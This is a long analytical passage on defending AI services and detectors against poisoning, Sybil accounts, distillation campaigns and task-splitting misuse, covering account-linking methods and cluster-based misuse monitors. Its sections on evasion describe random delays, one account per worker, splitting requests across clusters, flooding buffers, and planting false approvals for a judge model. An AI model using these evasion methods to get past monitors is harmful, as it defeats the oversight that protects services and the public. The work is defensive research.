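Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, studied a federated model that is itself a kind of alarm, unlike the models discussed so far, which learn to classify or predict. The security company F-Secure developed the model to detect suspicious program launches. For example, a word processor starting a command shell is a strong sign of an attack by email, although both programs are common.

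Each client counts how often each program starts each other program, and the server adds up the counts. A pair's score is roughly its observed frequency divided by the frequency expected if the two programs were unrelated. The server then sorts the scores into ten categories, using thresholds it calculates from their distribution. Category 1 contains the most ordinary 90 percent of launches, and higher categories contain increasingly rare ones.

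A hostile client can corrupt this detector in two ways. It can report false launches of the pair it intends to use later, which makes that pair look common. Or it can report many unrelated rare pairs, which fill the bottom of the distribution and lower the thresholds until the intended pair looks less unusual.

Marchal and colleagues tried the first attack on 3,149 client reports from one day. They chose five target pairs that started in categories 5 to 7, depending on the rule. The table shows how many of the five pairs the attackers moved into category 1 or 2. Trimming here removes only the highest counts.

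| Rule | One attacker | Five attackers | Ten attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reports scaled to equal totals, with 10% trimming | 4 | 5 | Not tested |
| Trimming 10% | 5 | 5 | Not tested |
| Trimming 30% | 2 | 5 | Not tested |
| Trimming 50% | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Median | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Ten attackers, only 0.3 percent of the clients, succeeded because most honest clients had no data on the target pairs. Between one and five honest clients had reported each pair, and the server took the median or trimmed mean over only the clients that reported it. Counting all the other clients as zeros would not have kept the detector working, because most pairs occur on fewer than ten clients. Nearly every median would be zero, and the model would lose most of what it had learned.

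The second attack needed only one client to move most of the targets from category 6 to category 4. None of the robust rules fully prevented it.

The rules also did harm when there was no attack. Marchal and colleagues compared each version of the detector with the original on pairs that at least one of the two placed in category 1 or 2. The median changed a pair's category by 0.92 on average, and 50 percent trimming changed it by 1.13. Some changes were as large as five categories, the same size as the change from 6 to 1 that an attacker would want.

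Screening out suspicious clients before adding the counts worked better. Marchal and colleagues summarised each client's report in 18 numbers describing how much of its activity falls into each of the rarer categories. They fitted an elliptical boundary around normal reports and discarded any report outside it. The screen caught every poisoned report in the tests with one attacker. When they divided the first attack among up to 50 clients, it missed one report in total. Without an attack, it changed the categories by only 0.14 on average.

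*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes a three-month trial on more than 40,000 reports a day. The screen discarded about 40 a day, or 0.1 percent, but the trial used a stricter standard for calling a report abnormal than the tests against divided attacks did. At the setting that caught the divided attacks, the screen wrongly discarded 6.1 percent of normal reports. The researchers had also designed the 18 numbers with these attacks in mind, and the simulated attackers did not try to evade the screen.

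Researchers examined 20 clients that the screen had flagged repeatedly during the trial. Five were servers running maintenance tasks, four ran rare but harmless software, three had only just installed the detector, three were installing software or troubleshooting, and one showed nothing abnormal. The researchers were glad to exclude reports from the other four: a malfunctioning machine, two undergoing authorised security tests, and one whose user was doing unusual work such as analysing malware. The screen therefore removed some of the clients with the rarest legitimate behaviour from the data used to train a detector meant to recognise rare behaviour.

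### From training to alarms

The thousand accounts have the same weakness if the service learns what is normal from the accounts themselves. Suppose it resets its baseline each month to the previous month's average score, and an adversary keeps 50 accounts 1 point above normal for a month. The daily total then averages 50 during that month, and the alarm fires on fewer than 1 day in 100. After the reset, the service subtracts those 50 points from every day's total. If the adversary then switches to the campaign in which 100 accounts score 1.5 higher, the alarm fires on about 20 days in 100 instead of 77. Capping scores at 3 would barely reduce this shift in the baseline, because few of the 50 accounts reach the cap.

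A median baseline would help against a large fault in a single account. One account stuck at 200 for the month would raise a mean-based baseline by 200 points in total, enough to keep the alarm from going off, but would leave the median almost unchanged. The median would make little difference against the 50 accounts, which would still shift the baseline by about 44 points. The service could instead keep a baseline from a period it trusts and check occasionally whether it is out of date. F-Secure's screen ran for all three months without retraining.

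Robust averages are much less suitable for the alarm's total than for training. Training fits a model to the typical client over many rounds. If a rule discards an unusual honest update in one round, the client can send another in the next, and honest updates may gradually correct an error that slips through. An alarm is meant to detect an unusual source, which may hold all the evidence. A false alarm that shuts down honest accounts also does its damage before the next day's scores arrive. The median can therefore work well for combining updates but very badly for finding 30 flagrant accounts.

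Momentum carries over more directly, because a CUSUM total for each account also accumulates persistent deviations that are too small to see on a single day. But an adversary who abandons an account after a week and opens another starts again with a total of zero, unless the service can link the two accounts.

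## Deciding which accounts count as one source

One person or organisation can have many accounts, so an adversary can get round any per-account limit by abandoning one account and opening another. An adversary with k accounts gets k allowances. If scores are capped at 3, one account can add 3 to the alarm's total, but 43 Sybil identities can add 129, enough to trip the alarm about half the time.

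An attacker may need relatively few fake accounts to sway a vote if most users don't take part. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, note that usually no more than 1 percent of a recommendation system's users vote on any one item. On a site with a million users, slightly more than 10,000 fake accounts could outvote the real users on an item.

### Many accounts with little traffic each

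In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly distilling its Claude models, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three campaigns made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies bought access from resellers known as proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

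In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The allegations rest mainly on logs that outsiders cannot check. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The table divides the reported traffic by the reported number of accounts.

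| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in all |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests for 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

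A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have forced the Alibaba operators to use 30,000 accounts to match the volume of their busiest day. It would hardly have affected the Moonshot relay, whose average account sent no more requests than an ordinary person might. A service has to work out which accounts belong together to detect campaigns like that one.

### What the accounts share

The simplest evidence that two accounts belong to one source is a detail they share, such as a payment card or a network address. Anthropic connected the accounts in the DeepSeek campaign through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It also used request metadata, the technical details sent with each request, to trace some of the accounts to individual researchers.

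An adversary willing to pay can remove many of these links. Anthropic's report on the Alibaba campaign describes nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that route traffic through home internet connections. Proxy services also use stolen API keys, the credentials that identify a customer's programs. A stolen key's payment history leads to the victim, so linking accounts by payment could group an innocent company with whoever stole its key.

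Campaign operators find it harder to avoid sending similar content, because they have to ask for what they want. Anthropic gives the example of an innocuous prompt for a data analyst that becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Monitors can detect such a pattern by clustering requests by content, but it is harder to see when a proxy service mixes these requests with those of unrelated customers.

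Links that the adversary doesn't need are much less useful. Several methods for finding fake accounts on social networks looked for tight clusters with few friendships outside, on the assumption that fake accounts would befriend one another. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), Yang, Wilson and colleagues tested this assumption on about 660,000 fake accounts from Renren, then the largest social network in China. Only 20 percent were friends with another fake account. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fake accounts, with about 135,000 friendships among themselves and 9.8 million with real users, so it was far from a separate cluster. The fake accounts existed to reach real people with advertisements, and befriending each other did little to help them do that.

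The fake accounts stood out in how they tried to befriend people. A limit of 40 friend requests an hour caught about 70 percent of the fake accounts in a sample without flagging any real ones. A detector that combined the request rate, the share of requests accepted, and how well an account's friends knew each other caught nearly 99 percent and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of real users.

### Finding accounts that act in step

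In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) describe a system that Facebook used against fake Likes. It links accounts by the Likes they give. Someone who sells Likes needs many accounts to like a customer's page, and will reuse the same accounts for the next customer because accounts are hard to get. The system therefore looks for at least n accounts that all liked the same m pages, with the Likes for each page falling within a short window. Facebook kept its real limits secret, but the paper's illustration uses 20 accounts, five pages and a one-week window.

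Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the program grows groups from random starting points:

1. It picks one Like at random, which gives a page and a time.
2. It finds accounts that liked that page at about that time, and looks for other pages that many of them also liked at about the same time as one another, until it has five pages.
3. For each page, it moves the centre of the window to the average time of the group's Likes.
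4. It keeps every account that liked enough of the five pages within their windows, and swaps in other pages if more of the group liked them.
5. It repeats the last two steps, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

One test at Facebook ran 5,000 of these searches in parallel on data with 3.3 billion Likes. Each page has its own time window, so waiting doesn't help the adversary. If 1,000 accounts like four pages together in January, 20 of them will still complete a suspicious group by liking a fifth page together in July.

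The result is a cap on what accounts can do together, which Beutel and colleagues call multi-user rate limiting. Suppose an adversary has 1,000 accounts and 100 pages to promote, and uses as many accounts as possible on each page in turn. All 1,000 can like the first four pages, but only 19 can like each of the other 96 in any one week. That makes 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes at once, compared with 100,000 without the limit.

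A cleverer adversary can do considerably better without finding the best strategy. Finding it is a version of a problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, and Beutel and colleagues take some comfort from the lack of a general solution. But if each account simply likes each page with a probability of 30 percent, the pages receive about 30,000 Likes, and the chance that any 20 accounts share any five pages is about 1 in 7,000. CopyCatch can counter this by accepting near matches. If matching on four pages out of five is enough, about 31 accounts will match on a typical set of five pages, and the search can find them. The adversary would then have to lower the probability to about 15 percent, which still yields about 15,000 Likes.

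### Recognising the software behind the accounts

An AI service records when each request arrives and when the answer ends. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) uses those two times to recognise the dispatcher, the part of an extraction campaign's software that decides which account sends each request.

Such software usually runs a fixed number of workers. Each worker sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends the next request, often from a different account. The accounts therefore take turns. If eight workers share 40 accounts, no more than eight requests are ever in progress, and the number stays unusually steady. Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for the individual accounts. For independent users the ratio is 1. For workers that are busy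 a fraction p of the time and choose at random among M accounts, it is

R = (1 − p)/(1 − p/M).

If workers are busy 80 percent of the time and there are 40 accounts, this gives 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2. A dispatcher that goes through its accounts in a fixed order produces a different pattern, because accounts next to each other on the list tend to be busy at overlapping times.

The method works best when another alarm has already identified part of a campaign. In Khilar's earlier work, a test based on content alone identified only 12 to 31 percent of a campaign's accounts, though it was rarely wrong about the ones it identified. The timing method uses such accounts as a seed and gives every other account three scores: how active it is while the seed accounts are idle, how often its requests start just after theirs end, and how active it is at the same moments as they are. It chooses among the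 three scores by hiding each seed account in turn and checking which score best recovers it.

Khilar tested the method on a small live server with simulated customers, and on three separate hours of real logs from Chutes, a public AI platform. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. Nobody knows which accounts belonged to campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups to the real traffic. With a fifth of the accounts known and 20 minutes of data, the method ranked a random member above a random outsider 94 to 100 percent of the time for four kinds of group.

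That measure makes any method look better than it is when outsiders far outnumber members. In one live test with 703 accounts, the method scored 97 percent on it for a group of 40 accounts whose dispatcher chose among them at random, but only 72 percent of the 40 highest-ranked accounts belonged to the group. That share was 29 percent when the dispatcher favoured the least busy account.

Searching without a seed was much less successful. In all three hours of Chutes traffic, it missed the simulated group it was meant to find. It did find 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. If a program had assigned the requests at random, the counts would typically have differed from their average by about 14, so the accounts were almost certainly taking turns in a fixed order. A later search found a second group, of 56 accounts. Khilar could not tell who ran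 either group or whether they were doing anything wrong.

The method is also fairly easy to evade. A random delay of up to two seconds before each request reduced the ranking accuracy for one simulated campaign from 91–97 percent to 69 percent. An adversary can also give each worker its own account, which makes the traffic look exactly like that of honest customers running automated jobs. If each account could send 15 requests a minute, the simulated adversary lost almost no speed by doing this. If each could send only three a minute and the adversary could run only eight workers, it kept 55 to 61 percent of its speed with the best way of hiding. An ordinary limit on each account can therefore force an adversary to give up speed to hide the connection between its accounts, even though it doesn't limit the group directly.

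All the campaigns in these tests were simulations that Khilar wrote, so it is hard to say how well the method would work against a real adversary. The documented campaigns seem to have used the kind of load balancing that the method detects, but operators who read the study could change how they balance load.

### One cap for a group

After linking accounts, a service has to decide how much they may count for together. Giving the whole group a single account's cap of 3 is simple but severe, since a company with 100 accounts would have no more influence than one person. A cap that grows with the square root of the group's size makes more sense. The total score of k innocent, independent accounts has a standard deviation of √k, so a cap of 3√k allows the group three standard deviations, just as a cap of 3 does for a single account. An adversary whose accounts are all linked would need about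 1,780 of them to reach the alarm's threshold, instead of 43.

The service doesn't need to find every account. If it finds 72 percent of a coalition, as in the live test above, and the remaining accounts keep their own caps, the adversary would need about 115 accounts to trip the alarm half the time. However, a list with that accuracy would also put about 30 innocent accounts in the adversary's group.

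A group cap also discards evidence of misuse. The 30 flagrant accounts add 90 to the total if each has its own cap, but only about 16 under a group cap. The service should therefore give each linked group its own alarm. Thirty innocent accounts have a combined standard deviation of about 5.5, so a group total of 90 is more than 16 standard deviations above normal. The alarm for the whole service catches the operator with 100 accounts on about three days in four. As a group, those accounts would be nearly 15 standard deviations above normal.

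These figures assume that the scores of innocent accounts in a group vary independently, which is unlikely if the accounts belong to colleagues. If the scores of 100 colleagues have a correlation of 0.1, their total has a standard deviation of 33 instead of 10. A threshold of 40 would then cause a false alarm about one day in nine. A service would have to set each group's cap and threshold from that group's past scores, and a newly discovered group may not have many.

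### Innocent people in the same group

Sharing software or a network connection is not evidence of misuse. In the live tests, Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. The timing method found this company more reliably than any of the campaigns. In the Chutes logs, it also picked out 16 accounts that had each sent exactly 273 requests, to 16 different models at the same moments. Someone was most likely comparing the models.

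If such honest groups are ten times as common as campaigns, only about 9 percent of the groups found by a search without a seed will be campaigns. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to decide what to investigate, but not to ban accounts automatically. Starting from a seed avoids much of the problem if the first alarm was right about what the seed accounts were doing.

Grouping accounts by network address causes similar mistakes. Students at a university may all reach a service through a few addresses, whereas an adversary with a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, has addresses all over the world. Mohaisen and Kim consider address tests useless against such an adversary. Suppose a service treats 200 students as one source, and 20 of them flagrantly misuse it. With each score capped at 3, these 20 add 60 to the group's total, just above a threshold of four standard deviations,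 or 57. The group's alarm will then correctly sound more often than not, but blocking the whole group would also block 180 innocent students. A cap like CopyCatch's does less harm to innocent users, because it restricts only what accounts do together.

Resellers create the opposite problem, because many people share one account. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A score for that account would mix this customer's requests with everyone else's, and a ban would cut off every customer.

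Some of the people affected may not know they are using the service. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's relay forwarded requests from people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Some accounts in the Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Linking accounts by infrastructure may therefore identify a reseller without showing which of its customers is responsible. Anthropic's policy is to trace the activity to an organisation and act against that organisation as a whole. If the attribution is correct, this should spare more bystanders than banning every account linked to a reseller.

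### Making extra accounts expensive

A service can also discourage people from opening many accounts by charging for each one. If an account costs $20, the 43 accounts that trip the capped alarm half the time cost $860, which might deter a prankster but would hardly deter a determined adversary. The 24,000 accounts in the February report would have cost $480,000, or about three cents per exchange, which a company training a large model could afford. A $20 fee would also keep out some honest users who have little money. And fees don't deter attackers who pay with someone else's money. Anthropic reports that proxy services open accounts with stolen credit cards.

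Other schemes require effort, which may mean having a computer solve a puzzle or a person pass a test that programs find difficult. Mohaisen and Kim point out that a botnet can solve the puzzles, and that an adversary can get people to solve the tests by posting them on another website and requiring visitors to solve them to get in. Honest users also have to keep doing this work when nobody is attacking.

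Gupta, Saia and Young (2019), in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses*, designed a puzzle scheme that reduces this burden. If the adversary spends T per unit of time and honest identities join at a rate of J, the honest users together spend at most about

√(T(J + 1)) + J,

up to a constant factor. When nobody attacks, the cost depends only on how many honest users join. When the adversary spends 100 times as much, the first term grows only tenfold. Gupta and colleagues also proved that no scheme of the same general type can do much better. But their guarantee is that fewer than half of all identities are hostile, which suits a system that decides by majority vote. The alarm for the thousand accounts needs far more protection, because just over 4 percent of the accounts can trip it. The scheme also assumes that the adversary has at most one eighteenth of the participants' computing power,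 which is doubtful when the adversary is an AI company and the other participants have laptops.

Identity checks go further than fees. Mohaisen and Kim cite an early result by John Douceur that a central authority that certifies each identity is potentially the only way to eliminate Sybil identities. Many decentralised networks have no such authority. A company that issues accounts can act as one, but it lacks reliable evidence of who is behind each account. Asking everyone for an identity document would provide some, but the company would have to collect sensitive records that could leak. It would also exclude people who have no suitable document and deter those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. Even then, an adversary could use keys stolen from customers who had passed the check.

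Anthropic takes a narrower approach. When its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or access from an unsupported country, they can require users to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it described as the routes fraudsters exploited most. Khilar cites a false-positive rate of under 0.1 percent for Anthropic's distillation classifiers. If identity checks triggered by suspected abuse were equally accurate, fewer than 1,000 in every million honest users would have to identify themselves.

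A service could also let people stay anonymous but give unverified accounts a lower request limit. If the limit were ten requests a day, the Alibaba operators would have needed 300,000 unverified accounts on their busiest day. That limit wouldn't restrict most occasional users or the Moonshot relay, whose accounts averaged about six requests a day.

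## Monitors that combine weak evidence across accounts

A service can look for related requests even when it can't tell which accounts are related. This matters most when someone splits a task across accounts, because the individual requests may not raise any account's score.

### Why one conversation holds so little evidence

Many harmful projects consist largely of ordinary work. Someone who wants to trick people into giving up their passwords needs a web page and an email, but so do thousands of honest businesses. A monitor can therefore infer very little from a request for either one alone.

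Suppose a task needs five pieces, and one innocent account in 100 asks for any given piece, independently of the others. Only one innocent account in ten billion would ask for all five, so an account that does so deserves a close look. But about 48,000 in every million would ask for exactly one, so five accounts that each ask for one piece would not stand out. Real requests are less independent. A web designer may well need several of the pieces, so even a request for all five is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

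A model deciding whether to refuse a request has the same difficulty. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, with 1,080 runs in total. Attackers who put every piece of a task in one prompt obtained at least half of the items on a checklist in 18.7 percent of runs. Sending the pieces one after another in the same conversation raised this success rate to 26 percent, and using a new conversation for each piece raised it to 37.4 percent. These rates are averages, and two of the nine models were not noticeably more vulnerable to splitting.

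Monitors do much better when all the pieces are in one transcript. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) found that monitors judging an agent's actions could rank a harmful transcript of this kind above a harmless one about 95 percent of the time. But all 17 monitor set-ups they tested were poor at raising their first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task.

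### A benchmark for split tasks

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (first released as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting helps an attacker and how well a defence can detect it. Existing tests were unsuitable, either because freely available models could already do the tasks or because well-guarded models didn't refuse them. For example, two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in one leading set.

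The researchers had a model rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused to give it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five. About 1 percent of the candidates met all three conditions, which left 50 questions on biology. A smaller set covered cybersecurity.

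The attacker used a weak model without safeguards to split each question and combine the strong model's answers, and could query the strong model 12 times per question. The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, along with the best result from four jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse).

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split requests | Split requests after training the weak model to split |
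|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 19 | 45 | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 47 | 42 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 67 | 53 | 66 |
| o3 | 31 | 57 | 52 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 71 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 89 | 79 | 82 |

Splitting had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question. But the rise in accuracy from 1 to 51 percent overstates how much GPT-5 helped the attacker. The weak model got about 30 percent right when it answered the parts itself, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points.

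Attackers with better models of their own may gain less. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73 percent of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 34 to 71 percent, partly because it had refused some questions when asked directly. The gains were also smaller on the cybersecurity questions.

### Remembering the most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues first tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on single requests. It ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 71 percent of the time for jailbreaks but only 60 percent for split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 89 and 76 percent.

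The defence can also look at a user's history. The simplest version reads the most recent requests, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of view by sending enough harmless ones. An alternative keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old, and gives them to a language model that decides whether to block the user. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the ranking accuracy from 71 to 86 percent. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 76 to 79 percent.

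The buffer's main advantage is that harmless requests don't dilute the evidence. When one in 400 of an attacker's requests was harmful and the defence was set to catch 90 percent of cases, only 0.4 percent of the flags on single requests were correct. With the buffer, 18 percent of the flags on users were correct, so more than four in five flagged users were still innocent.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) supports selecting evidence before judging it. The paper compared a judge that saw one session at a time with a model that read the entire log. Both lost about half their ability to catch attacks when the evidence was visible only across sessions, even though the log fitted easily into the model's context window. Detection fell least with a buffer of 50 high-ranking fragments. The test had only 54 scenarios in each of its two sets and used models from one developer,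 so it is better evidence for the general design than for any particular detection rate.

But a buffer with a fixed number of places is vulnerable to repetition. Isak and Dressman copied the messages from one attack session until they crowded other evidence out of a 20-place buffer. The share of attacks caught was 59 percent without copying, rose to 70 percent with five copies, and fell to 43 percent with 25.

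Their own monitor, Magnet, avoids this by recording which components of known attacks a user has obtained. It counts each component only once (a cap) and raises an alarm when the user has enough different components of one attack (a quorum). Magnet caught 75 percent of attacks in the main test, compared with 72 percent for the buffer and 45 percent for a monitor that judged each session separately. However, an expert has to list the components of each attack in advance.

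Magnet and the 2025 buffer are both designed for an attacker who uses one account. If someone sends 30 requests from 30 accounts, each buffer holds only one request, and the judge again has to read them one at a time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that rotating accounts costs money and may itself leave traces.

### The online monitor

Four of the same researchers helped design the monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026, which pools conversations from different accounts. It works on contexts, meaning a request together with the conversation so far. For each new request, it takes these steps:

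1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor gives the context a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model converts the context into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that contexts with similar content get similar numbers.
3. **Assign to a cluster.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. If the best match is close enough, the context joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. The monitor also merges clusters that repeatedly attract the same contexts.
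4. **Remove duplicates.** Each cluster keeps a buffer of suspicious contexts, sorted by score, without repeated copies.
5. **Add the highest scores.** The sum of the k highest scores in the cluster must exceed a threshold.
6. **Count the suspicious contexts.** At least k earlier contexts must also score above a set level.
7. **Ask a language model.** If the cluster passes both tests, a language model reads the most suspicious contexts together and decides whether to allow or refuse the new request.

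A request can also reach the language model without passing the cluster tests, if its own score is high but not high enough for an immediate refusal.

If 100,000 stored contexts form 2,000 clusters, the monitor can compare a request with 2,000 cluster centres instead of 100,000 contexts.

Clustering also removes most of the noise from unrelated accounts. Suppose that 20 of the thousand accounts score 1.5 higher than usual. They add only 30 to the total, less than one standard deviation, so the alarm for the whole service fires on about one day in 900. If clustering puts them in a group with 20 harmless accounts, the group's total has a standard deviation of only 6.3, and an alarm set at four standard deviations for that group fires on about 77 days in 100. However, testing more groups produces more false alarms. If the service divides all its accounts into 25 such groups, a false alarm occurs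 about every three and a half years instead of every 86.

### Contexts, sessions and accounts

Several of the steps limit how much a single piece of evidence can contribute, but none of them limits an account directly.

| Part of the monitor | Effect | Unit it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Score between 0 and 1 | Caps the contribution at 1 | Context |
| Removing duplicates | Stops identical copies from adding up | Distinct text |
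| Sum of the k highest scores | Ignores the rest of the cluster, so the sum cannot exceed k | Context |
| At least k scores above a level | Acts as a quorum | Context |
| Final language model | Gives more weight to evidence from several sessions | Session |

Suppose k is 5, the sum must exceed 3.5 and the level is 0.6. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 3.6, but the quorum fails because only three are above 0.6. Five scores of 0.8 pass both tests, whether they come from five accounts or from five conversations in one account.

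The last step partly makes up for this, because the language model's instructions describe repetition within one session as weaker evidence than similar activity in several sessions. But one account can open many sessions, and the model receives session identifiers but not account identifiers. A service that wanted to require a quorum of accounts could count only the highest score from each account in a cluster. The account with five conversations would then contribute 0.8 instead of 4. The service could also apply this rule to groups of accounts linked by payment or timing.

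The sum of the k highest scores resembles the top-r sums used in statistics, and is likewise vulnerable to a source that keeps reporting false data. An adversary who wanted to cause false alarms could fill a cluster with suspicious requests on a topic that many innocent people ask about. Those people's requests would then go to the language model more often, and only that model would still protect them from wrongful refusals.

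As with other quorums, a large coalition can also stay below the required level. In this example, 50 contexts that score 0.55 each would never reach it.

Raising the quorum makes a monitor harder to trigger but gives the attacker more time. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with another monitor that pools requests from all users. The monitor uses a model trained to place fragments of the same harmful task close together, and refuses a request if enough earlier ones are nearby. The false-positive rate was below 0.2 percent in each case.

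| Similar earlier requests required | Harmful tasks interrupted | Average position of the first refused request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With a quorum of three, the monitor cannot refuse a request until the fourth, so the attacker gets three answers first, which may be enough to finish many tasks. Sun and colleagues chose a quorum of one for this reason, but that lets a single earlier request make the monitor refuse someone else's similar request.

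### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested both monitors with an attack in which one model directs others, which do separate jobs without knowing the overall goal. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises. When it directed GPT-5.2 models, it solved 37 to 40 percent. GLM-5, a stronger director, solved 90 percent alone and gained little or nothing from the helpers.

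The researchers inserted 50 of these attacks into harmless traffic and repeated the test five times with different samples of that traffic. Both the standard monitor and the new one used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so the comparison mainly measures the value of pooling. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused anything.

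| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Online, range of settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The standard monitor needed a false-positive rate of 9.01 percent, more than twice as high, to catch 85 percent of campaigns at 100 to 1. The improvement is useful but not large in absolute terms. The test used 50 attacks, so the difference between 55 and 65.8 percent is five or six attacks. Repeating the test with new harmless traffic doesn't show how well the result would hold for other attacks.

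The online monitor also caught campaigns earlier. At its more sensitive setting, its 99th-percentile detection time was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 percent of campaigns. Part of this improvement comes from catching more campaigns, because the researchers gave each missed campaign a detection time equal to its full length.

Ordinary users would rarely notice a delay, because the response time stayed close to the standard monitor's for about 99 percent of requests. Only the small share that went to the final language model took much longer.

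The false positives would be more noticeable. At a rate of 1.47 percent, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. This might be tolerable if the monitor only sent those conversations for a further automatic check, but not if it banned accounts.

### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and could clear the monitor's memory, which real attackers normally can't do.

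They found two main weaknesses. The first was that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster contained enough evidence to trigger a review. If the clustering splits the group of 40 accounts into two equal clusters, each with half of the misuse accounts, the chance that at least one alarm fires on a given day falls from 77 to 45 percent. With four clusters it falls to 19 percent. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of a single one. This brings related requests back together but also adds more harmless conversations.

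The second weakness was that ambiguous contexts stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. To fix this, the researchers removed duplicates, sorted the contexts by suspicion and showed only the top k to the final model. An ambiguous context now matters less once more suspicious ones arrive. If few arrive, though, it may remain among the top k for a long time, because none of these changes removes contexts based on age. Deleting old contexts would help innocent users but also attackers who are willing to wait.

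Some attackers tried to mislead the final language model by planting false approvals in the text it would read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82 percent. It caught all 29 sessions in which the attackers split a task within one conversation.

The monitor also helped detect ordinary jailbreaks, although it was not designed to. People developing a jailbreak try many variations, often under different user identities, and the variations tend to fall into the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Additional text within the same conversation improved detection only up to a few thousand tokens.

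The exercise provides less evidence about adversaries who want to cause false alarms, because all four strategies that emerged were ways of getting harmful requests past the safeguards, not of getting innocent users refused.

### How far the simulation reaches

The simulated traffic can be used to compare two monitors under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often either would be right on a real service. The harmless conversations came mostly from collections of programming, customer-service and web-browsing tasks. The harmful ones came from one attack program working on security exercises. Some of the clustering may therefore depend on the style of that program or the subject of the exercises rather than on features that real campaigns share.

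The definition of misuse also makes the task easier. Brown and colleagues treated every exercise of this kind as forbidden, although students and security professionals use them for training. They say they chose this policy for the experiment and don't recommend it for real services. A service that allows such work would have to separate attackers from honest users asking about the same subject, and both groups would often fall into the same clusters.

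Harmful conversations are probably also much rarer than one in 100 on a large service. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. This would be expected of a buffer with limited places, because more harmless conversations score high by chance and can displace the real evidence. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested an adaptation of the design with harmless traffic that included matched benign requests, and found that it blocked no attacks within the permitted rates of wrongful refusal.

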